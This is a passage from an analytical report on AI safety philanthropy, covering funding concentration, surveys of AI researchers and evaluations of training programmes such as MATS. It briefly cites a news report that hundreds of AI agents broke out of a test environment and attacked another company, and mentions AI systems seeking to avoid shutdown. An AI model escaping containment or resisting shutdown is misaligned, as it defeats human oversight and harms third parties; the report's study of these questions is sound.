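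This ratio matters if every new generation of AI systems needs its own safety work, because safety researchers then have to keep pace with AI companies. It matters less if a fixed set of discoveries would be enough. Doubling the investment in AI would not make those discoveries more expensive, although it might leave less time to find them.

AI safety funding is also often compared with climate philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. This implies that AI safety received $450 million to $750 million in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, and Longview directed less than $30 million, for a total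 of under $240 million. Coefficient Giving may have used a broader definition of AI safety for the comparison. Climate philanthropy was about 40 to 60 times as large as the three funders' total.

The ratio is also out of date. If climate philanthropy has stayed at its 2023 level and AI safety gets between $1.5 billion and $1.85 billion in 2026, climate now gets only about five to ten times as much.

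The gap in jobs is much bigger. About 690,000 people had green jobs in 2023 in the UK alone, compared with the 1,100 people counted as working on AI safety worldwide. But many green jobs are ordinary commercial work, such as installing solar panels. A fair equivalent for AI would include every engineer who makes AI products more reliable, and nobody has counted them.

### Where money is still scarce

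Some work gets little money because the main donor, Good Ventures, doesn't want to fund it, including some projects that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. For example, Coefficient Giving says some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but not suit Good Ventures. A right-of-centre group also benefits from having recognisably right-of-centre funders, and a group that works on European policy benefits from European ones.

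In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could usually point outside donors to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving wants to attract donors, so it has an incentive to overestimate, and the estimate predates most of the growth in 2026. Still, outside donors plausibly have some advantage if the largest donor stays out of part of the field.

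Other funders worry about controversy too. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It also admitted that confusion in the 2026 process had led it to leave out some applications its evaluators had recommended.

Location also limits who can get funding. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years, but only for research in the UK. A $5 million fund from the training-data company Mercor accepts only applicants in the US or the UK, and a programme run by two US government agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, accepts only US universities. Astralis focuses on Europe and on Asia, including China, where it considers work on safety and international cooperation neglected. Its planned $100 million would be about 5% of the 2026 total.

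*We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, argues that independent researchers and early-stage projects are often too small for large funders or outside their networks. In 2026 grantmaking.ai ran a round that drew 581 applications and gave $1 million to 33 of them, about $30,000 each on average. Reviewers had endorsed 91 projects. Funding the other 58 at the same average would have cost less than $2 million, or under 0.2% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

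The Long-Term Future Fund used to make many of these small grants, with 100 to 200 a year until 2024, but it made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot has since taken on much of this work, with more than 1,200 grants worth about $9 million by November, so the shortage may be easing. Small grants can matter a good deal. *Regranting in 2026*, a Manifund fundraising post, gives the example of the research group Timaeus, which started with $143,000 in 2023 and later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million. Manifund naturally chose a success, so a donor can't tell from this case how often such grants work out.

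Research agendas also differ greatly in size. The 2025 count lists about 120 people in interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and about eight in agent foundations (mathematical work on how goal-seeking systems reason and behave). The interpretability figure is too high because the count puts each organisation in a single category, so it includes all 40 people listed at Anthropic, but the difference is still large. A fund for research on corrigibility (designing AI that lets people correct it or shut it down) gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

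*A genealogy of AI safety* follows 18 research directions from 2005 to mid-2026 and finds that funding and researchers' attention rarely coincide, and that one often follows the other by years. A lack of funding could therefore mean that funders are late to a promising idea, but some agendas have also lost researchers. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long the main centre for agent foundations research, switched to advocacy in 2024.

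### Dependence on one donor

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in Manifund's table for 2025. One way to measure concentration is to square each funder's share, add the squares and divide 1 by the sum. Ten equal funders would score 10. The 2025 score is 1.8, so the money was slightly more concentrated than if two equal funders had supplied it all. The 2026 score is about 3 if every funder carries out its plans, or 2.1 using the lower total of $1.5 billion.

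These numbers are based on each row being a separate donor, which isn't quite true. Moskovitz, who finances Good Ventures with his wife, Cari Tuna, also provides $29 million of the roughly $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Moskovitz and Tallinn also both give to Lightcone Commons. But Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund pass on money from several donors.

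A field that depends heavily on one funder can have plenty of money and still be fragile. If Coefficient Giving halved its 2026 commitments, AI safety would lose $500 million, slightly more than the lower estimate of what all the other funders in the table would give combined. The field lost a smaller funder in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt and his FTX Future Fund closed. The fund had given AI safety projects perhaps $32 million between February and August, and some recipients had to return their grants.

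The main donor's mistakes also affect the whole field. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to act on the view that better AI systems were making technical safety research more productive. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already funded some of that research. Without a second funder, those researchers would have had to wait for Coefficient Giving to change its mind.

Many organisations try to protect themselves by taking only a minority of their money from any one source. If a group wants Good Ventures to provide no more than half its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research non-profit with a fairly broad funding base. But not every organisation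 can limit its reliance on a single source while one funder supplies 72% of the total.

New donors may diversify AI safety funding less than their number suggests, because many own shares in the same few companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) ties the next increase in safety funding to two companies' stock market listings. A fall in AI share prices would simultaneously reduce what many of these donors could give.

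Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies may also be reluctant to pay for work that would cost those companies money. Some funders guard against this. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. By default, Coefficient Giving gives away any shares it acquires in AI companies, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

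Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. According to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Anthropic will own the fund outright, so it will control the fund's decisions and can choose how much to disclose. A group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI companies might lose credibility if it took this money, so it would still depend on the few donors who have no stake in those companies.

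## What has talking to AI researchers shown about tractability?

Most AI researchers who answer surveys want society to put more effort into safety research, but far fewer have said they might do it themselves. Both answers matter to funders because most AI safety funding pays for people's time. If the people who know AI systems best reject concerns about safety, a funder can't easily hire them.

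Suppose doubling the number of qualified researchers on a problem would solve 1% of it, and returns are logarithmic. If researchers are willing to move into the field, a funder that doubles its budget also doubles its staff and solves 1% of the problem. If few are willing, much of the new money may go into higher salaries for researchers already in the field. A doubled budget that buys only 20% more researchers solves about 0.26% of the problem (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 2 = 0.26), so the money does about a quarter as much good. The funder can train students instead, but that takes years, and the students need supervisors.

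Researchers can also judge better than foundation staff whether a line of research might work. But their enthusiasm for a problem doesn't make it easy to solve. Mathematicians have wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859 and still don't have one.

### The 25 conversations in 2016

Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy looked for sceptics by requesting 35 conversations with AI researchers, and held 25. About three quarters of those were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs, and the rest were with students and junior researchers.

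Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy met fewer strong sceptics among AI researchers than it had expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question. Those with views mostly seemed to support Open Philanthropy's goals, though Karnofsky warned that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written. The conversations made the team slightly more positive about the cause.

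The refusals make this result less reassuring. The team spoke to "a couple" of highly sceptical researchers, or about 8% of the 25. A few prominent researchers declined to talk, and the team suspected that they were highly sceptical too. If there were three of them and the suspicion was right, strong sceptics would make up 14% of the 35. If all ten researchers the team did not speak to were strong sceptics, the share would be 34%. That would still be a minority, but prominent researchers influence what their students and colleagues work on, so losing them could hurt recruitment disproportionately.

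The researchers also knew they were talking to a foundation that could fund work in their field, which gave them a reason to be polite, so Karnofsky was right to update only slightly.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, held longer conversations in February and March 2022. They are now dated, since they took place before ChatGPT and Gates used GPT-3 as an example of what AI could do. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates spoke to 97 researchers. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and other people recommended the remaining five. The sample was fairly junior, with 38 PhD students and only three full professors.

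Gates recruited by cold email, offered payment, and did not mention AI safety in the invitation. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, which favoured friendly people who had time to talk or wanted the money. At that rate, 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 emails. Although Gates selected people at random, the interviews are therefore much weaker evidence about the profession than they would be if most people had agreed to talk.

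Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates presented the argument that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. During the conversations, 55 people accepted this argument and 58 rejected it, so at least 18 did both at different points. Some of those who rejected it expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or expected testing to catch it before release. The researchers also disagreed about whether such systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down. These counts are rough, because one person labelled most of the answers and nobody checked all the labels.

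Fifty-five people told Gates whether they would be interested in working on alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Thirteen of them (24%) were potentially interested, but Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If nobody else in the sample was interested, the share of the whole sample was 13%.

Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or better incentives. These answers are fairly encouraging, because a funder can provide courses, grants and lists of open problems. Others said alignment was not their problem, they had different priorities, or they would need to see examples in existing systems. The last objection is weaker now. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another AI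 company in 2026.

Gates contacted the participants again five to six months later, and 95% responded. About half (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. I think 15% is a lot for one conversation, but participants were judging the cause themselves and reporting it to the project that had interviewed them. A new action could also be much smaller than a change of research topic.

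It would be useful to know in advance which researchers will respond well. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for demographic and other patterns in the interviews, but found the process messy and gave up on publishing the full working.

### Which safety texts did researchers like?

Gates and Collin Burns then ran a small pilot study of introductory texts and talks about AI safety. They chose authors at random from three 2021 machine-learning conferences. Gates reports that 28 researchers rated the material from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, the EA Forum version of the write-up, adds that a few items had 29 or 30 raters.

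The top item of the eight was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who was one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016. Gates's talk about the interviews came second. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below an article by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers preferred technical material written by other machine-learning researchers. In written comments, they often objected to philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

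The ranking is awkward for funders, because Carlsmith's argument is one of the main sources for a high estimate of scale. Researchers may like a text because it says little about the danger that makes the cause important. One reader noted that Steinhardt's series discusses AI risk only briefly, mostly in part of its last post, and that an article on another subject could have ranked first. A researcher who gives a text 7 out of 7 may be no more worried after reading it. The study is a reasonable guide to what to send a machine-learning researcher first, but it had so few raters that even the order of the texts is uncertain.

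Neither Gates's two studies nor Karnofsky's conversations had a control group. Gates could have measured the effect of an interview by talking to a random half of the volunteers only about their own research, then later asking both halves the same questions. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of the interview from that of six months of AI news.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed far more people. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth survey in a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate most of the events that have recently made AI risk prominent.

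| Survey | Respondents | Median probability of human extinction or a similar outcome | Want more priority for safety research | Date by which high-level machine intelligence is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 69% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | about 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

High-level machine intelligence here means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The risk figures come from two slightly different questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI will be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The 2023 and 2024 figures give the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

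The median doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion changed less than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so a fairly small increase in the share giving 10% or more was enough to double the median once that share passed half. In 2023, AI Impacts found that the share was between a third and a half, depending on the question. In 2024 it was 51%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the fourth survey.

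Support for safety research rose most between 2016 and 2022 and has hardly changed since. This result is more relevant to recruitment, but respondents can say that society should do more without committing to do anything themselves. Supporting safety research also doesn't imply wanting AI development to slow down. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one, 34% a faster one and 29% the current one.

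*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of the survey series. Just over half of those asked called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. A majority also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on now. Researchers who accept that a problem is important may therefore still believe they have good reasons to work on something else.

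### Who didn't answer?

For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less. These researchers are some of the people a safety funder would most like to recruit.

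A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the previous round of the survey, which had a 15% response rate, and that they would have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply to part of this. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%, so committed safety advocates can't have produced that figure.

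Many dismissive researchers may have ignored the invitation. If the people who didn't reply in 2024 were only half as likely as respondents to want more safety research, the true share would be about 40%, not 72%. That may be too pessimistic, because a separate survey of 524 conference authors also found a strong majority in favour. But even 40% of the profession would be thousands of people.

People who gather because they are interested in the risk give much more extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median answer among the audience at a Harvard event was between 40% and 60% before anyone had spoken. Among 59 attendees of a 2026 summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety, the median was 25%. A funder who judged researchers' opinions from such meetings would badly overestimate how many share these views.

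The wording of a question can affect the answers even more than the choice of sample. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions, so its survey includes a controlled experiment, though only on wording. In 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they said 2098. A 56-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a strong reason not to treat the 10% risk figure as precise.

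### Why researchers disagree

In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

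Some AI researchers may be unconcerned because they haven't read the arguments. If so, explaining the arguments might persuade them, which would make outreach a good use of money. But people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it, so their lack of concern may have come first. In Gates's interviews, people who had already heard of AI alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument for it.

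Researchers also disagree about whether present methods lead to AGI. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey from October 2026 in which 52% of 103 researchers thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, while 22% thought it already existed. The second survey is too small, and its sample too different, to show a trend between the two. Someone who expects dangerous AI to use methods not yet invented has a reason, similar to Ord's argument about nearsightedness, to postpone safety research.

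Others worry more about something else. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers in 2025, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The response rate was 4%, but the result is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still think mostly about fake videos. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Some of the 72% who want more safety research may therefore want different research from the kind AI safety funders pay for.

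There is more agreement about smaller disasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. A funder may find it easier to recruit sceptics to work on preventing such events, and some of that research would also help against larger ones.

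### What researchers do

Signing a public statement usually requires little of the signer. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and other company leaders signed it in 2023, and their companies went on building more powerful systems.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. That is about 12 times the number of technical safety staff counted at four leading companies in 2025. Even if that count was several times too low, most signatories probably didn't work on technical safety, so concern had spread well beyond the safety teams. Employees who signed also risked annoying their employers, so the letter is better evidence than an anonymous survey. But people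 who want AI companies to move more slowly don't necessarily want to do safety research, and some may want a slower pace because they doubt that safety research can keep up.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 and, NDTV reports, said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Resigning is a greater sacrifice than voicing concern, so it is strong evidence that he meant what he said, but it adds nobody to the safety field unless he takes up safety work.

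SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research held with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. People who share the concern can draw opposite conclusions about where to work. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says that safety staff are overrepresented, so we can't tell from the interviews how common either choice is.

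Grant applications are more useful evidence for a funder than survey answers, because proposing a project takes more commitment than ticking a box. Researchers had to propose projects to apply for Musk's grants in 2015, although some may have relabelled work they were already doing. The safety field has also grown since 2022, but the headcounts don't distinguish established researchers who changed topic from new graduates and people in policy jobs.

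A funder could expand AI safety considerably by persuading a small share of AI researchers. If 13% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts contacted were potentially interested in alignment, as in Gates's sample, that would be about 2,600 people. If one in ten of them moved into safety work, the 600 technical safety staff counted in 2025 would grow by over 40%. The 13% is probably too high for researchers in general, because few people answered Gates's emails, but a quarter of that rate would still allow growth of about 10%.

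This makes researchers' scepticism a smaller obstacle than it seems, at least while the field is small. Karnofsky, Gates and AI Impacts recorded what researchers believed and said they might do, but did not follow people into safety research to see whether their work reduced the danger. Training programmes have at least tracked where their participants went next.

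## What have grants and training programmes shown about building the field?

Grants and training programmes have helped hundreds of people start working on AI safety, and most of them seem to stay. The figures don't show how many would have entered the field anyway, because programmes usually report only on the people they accepted. Older fields, where we have several decades of hindsight, offer some evidence about what field-building can do.

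### What older fields suggest

*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), written for Open Philanthropy, examines how several young fields grew and what donors did for them. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI safety as it stood in mid-2016 and had usable histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and warns that he is more likely to be wrong about the other fields.

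He mainly found that funders have tried most of the obvious methods and that these often work. To build an academic field, funders pay for workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres. To build an advocacy movement, they pay for student clubs, local gatherings and popular media.

Bioethics is his most impressive example. Its funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of medical schools did, and the bioethicists had written a textbook that teachers could use.

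Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, but he also thinks they got lucky. Baker, one of the historians he cites, points out that Europe had the same new medical technologies and ethical problems, but European medical societies kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier experts. The American Medical Association had left such questions to each doctor's conscience, so courts and legislators looked elsewhere for advice. The grants therefore seem to have worked partly because nobody else was giving that advice. AI safety had a similar opening in 2015, but it may have less of one now that AI companies employ their own safety researchers.

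The economic analysis of law also grew quickly. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised money for seminars, fellowships and a research centre. Of his 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, and by 1990 about 40% of US federal judges had attended his courses. But the field still had plenty of easy discoveries to make. One professor recalled articles that a major law review accepted only four days after the author had the idea. The same fellowships would have produced less in a field where good ideas were harder to find.

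Muehlhauser also looked at two fields that hardly grew, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology (a proposal to build things atom by atom with tiny machines). Advocates of both sought public attention before they had done much technical work, and dismissed established scientists in neighbouring fields, who then tried to keep them out. If this explains the slow growth, it is a useful warning for AI safety, but Muehlhauser isn't sure that it does. The fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

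His cases can't show how often field-building succeeds, because he found many of them in histories of philanthropy, which are more likely to describe a field that grew than one that received $10 million and disappeared.

### The 2015 grant round

The grant round funded by Musk's gift was the first large test of these methods in AI safety. The Future of Life Institute (2015) chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants, or about one in eight, and planned to give them about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Tegmark (2015) explained in *And the winners are…* that the money would cover three years and that most projects would start by September.

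The Future of Life Institute had planned to give only about $6 million, and Open Philanthropy contributed another $1,186,000. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Open Philanthropy had worked closely with the institute while it received and assessed the proposals.

The awards varied a lot in size. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $1.5 million, over a fifth of the total, for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, and $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. AI Impacts received one of the smaller awards. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported that $49,310 from this round and $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website.

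AI Impacts went on to run the surveys of AI researchers that funders still rely on, so this grant looks like a bargain, although another donor might have paid for the researcher. The survival of one group is also weak evidence about the other 36. A better test would be to count how many of the winning teams were still working on AI safety after the money ran out, and do the same for the 260 or so unsuccessful applicants, who had also proposed safety research that year. Some of them may have found the money elsewhere.

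### What the main programmes report

MATS places early-career researchers with experienced mentors for about ten weeks. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full-scale programme, and its *Summer 2026* lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In autumn 2026 MATS moved from two fellowships a year to three.

When MATS was raising money for 2026, it put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. That cost has probably risen, because the stipend of $19,200 and computing worth $24,000 that MATS offers for winter 2027 come to $43,200 before housing, meals and travel.

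MATS now says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It previously reported 80% for alumni from before 2025. The newest alumni have had less time to find a job, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that results are getting worse.

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning in alignment or in AI control (methods for keeping untrusted AI systems from doing harm), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. The first two groups make up 78% of those who replied. Among all the alumni, the share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. It is probably well above 36%, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer its surveys,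 so 78% may be too high.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids some of this problem by looking up people's profiles instead of surveying them. It covers more than 600 current and former fellows of MATS and eight other programmes, and finds that around 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. The author judged each profile by eye, without a formal definition of AI safety work, and calls the result preliminary. Still, the result agrees with MATS's figures, which makes it less likely that most survey non-respondents had left the field.

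BlueDot Impact works with far more people, most of whom are at an earlier stage. Coefficient Giving said in October 2025 that BlueDot's online courses had trained over 4,500 people, including some who now work at the United Nations, the UK's AI safety institute and large AI companies. The same article also describes the 4,500 as people who enrolled, which is a much earlier step than working in the field. A donor can't infer from a few impressive alumni what share of students changed career.

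BlueDot's grants are more direct, and average about $7,200. It offers rapid grants of up to $20,000 and decides on them in five days on average, according to Manifund. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it handed BlueDot its own programme for people changing career. BlueDot now offers these people up to $200,000 each and decides in about 12 days. Most of its grants are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge what they achieved.

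AI Safety Camp is a part-time online programme in which teams work on research projects. Two organisers ran its ninth edition for 133 participants. Because each place costs so little, a programme like this can be cost-effective with a much lower success rate than MATS. The discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* gives one reason to expect a lower rate. A reader who runs online programmes noticed that people in the essay's case studies had often entered the field after someone encouraged them personally, frequently at a workshop or other in-person event.

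Programmes also share alumni. One respondent to the MATS survey would have preferred to attend a year later, after studying more machine learning at ARENA, which trains people for technical safety work. More than 10% of the fellows in the independent count went on to another fellowship. If several programmes each count the same person as a success, adding up their results will exaggerate what they achieved together.

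### Who would have entered anyway?

The number of people a programme adds to the field is

additional entrants = participants × (share who enter with the programme − share who would have entered without it)

MATS has a reasonable estimate of the first share but not of the second. The table shows how much the second share matters, assuming a place costs $40,800 and 75% of fellows end up in the field.

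| Share who would have entered anyway | Additional entrants per 100 fellows | Cost per additional entrant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | $81,600 |
| 50% | 25 | $163,200 |
| 65% | 10 | $408,000 |
| 70% | 5 | $816,000 |

The same placement rate can accompany a tenfold difference in cost. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to people who would have entered the field anyway but may start sooner or do better work as a result.

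There is good reason to expect the second share to be high. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 fellowship and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the fellowship's selection data, found that a reference from an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind. Someone with such a reference has probably already entered the field or soon will. More careful selection of people who are likely to succeed raises a programme's placement rate, but makes that rate a weaker measure of what the training achieved.

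In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This is weak evidence of the programme's effect, because "possibly" can mean even a small chance. About a quarter said that MATS had brought their publication forward by at least a month, and 8% said it had made the work much better. One respondent said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The answer about Timaeus was that something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

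Alumni know a lot about what they got from a programme, but they can only guess at the career they would have had without it. They may also feel grateful to the people asking. A later survey of MATS alumni, in 2025, had 123 respondents. An analysis on the same unsigned site treats its results as an upper bound on the programme's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Respondents most often credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people) and strengthening their résumé (30), while 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference.

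Better skills make the field more productive, but a stronger résumé may only change who gets a job. If an organisation with one vacancy hires a MATS fellow over an equally good applicant without the fellowship, MATS can report a success although the field is no larger or better. References are more useful than a stronger résumé if they help employers find the better researcher.

Even a genuine addition to the field may not produce useful research. MATS reports more than 215 publications in four years and over 17,000 citations. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, but the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong. Whether work appears as a forum post or a conference paper does not determine its value. Citations are better evidence than job titles because they show that other researchers paid attention to the work, but researchers also cite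 each other's work in areas that turn out not to matter.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

A programme could learn much more by following the people it almost accepted. Suppose it ranks its applicants and has room for 120. The people ranked 110th and 130th are probably very similar, but only one gets a place. If many such pairs have different careers two years later, the programme is the most likely reason.

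This comparison measures the programme's effect on applicants near the cutoff, the people a larger budget would let in. A donor deciding whether to pay for 20 more fellows doesn't need to know what the programme did for the strongest applicants, because they would get a place anyway.

MATS is well placed to compare its lowest-ranked fellows with applicants on its waiting list, which had about 63 people in summer 2026. One year's data wouldn't be enough. If 75% of the 60 lowest-ranked fellows and 60% of the people on the waiting list were working in AI safety two years later, the difference would be 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points. Combining four groups of this size would reduce the margin to about 8 points. The evaluator would also have to work with many lists, since each mentor or research group at MATS ranks its own applicants.

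The selection data suggest that the comparison would be fair. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did, though it may still help screen out weak applicants, since only people who got in were rated. If MATS can't tell which borderline applicants will do best, it would lose little by choosing among them at random, and this would make the comparison fairer still.

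However, some people who narrowly miss a place later get in from the waiting list, and others join a different fellowship or apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied before. If most unsuccessful applicants find another fellowship, the comparison shows what MATS adds to a field that already has other programmes. A donor to MATS needs to know that, but Coefficient Giving, which funds several of these programmes, also needs to know what they achieve together.

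Competition for jobs can also distort comparisons between fellows and people on the waiting list. If a fellow takes a job that someone on the waiting list would have had, the gap between the groups grows by two, because one group gains a job and the other loses one, even though the field hasn't grown.

Researchers outside AI safety have made similar comparisons. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) used records of applicants for US biomedical fellowships between 1996 and 2008, and found that the fellowships had a positive effect on later research careers. Such studies are not routine even in established sciences. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* describes the evidence on grants for research abroad as very limited, and cites only one earlier study, which compared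 successful and unsuccessful applicants for a Swiss grant.

MATS has the records it would need for a study of this kind. The 2026 analysis makes ten recommendations for the next round of selection, including keeping better track of people who apply again, but none is to find out what happened to applicants who didn't get in.

### How the Center for AI Safety modelled its programmes

Without such comparisons, a funder has to estimate the missing quantities. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) does this with published code. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

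For each year of a participant's career, the Center multiplies seven numbers:

research hours × type of researcher × ability × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI

It adds up the results over 60 years, subtracts what the same person would have produced without the programme, and divides by the cost.

In the Center's simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates. They graduate in two years, and each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. With the programme, they would work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 years, or 1.16 QARYs. Ten students add 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per million dollars.

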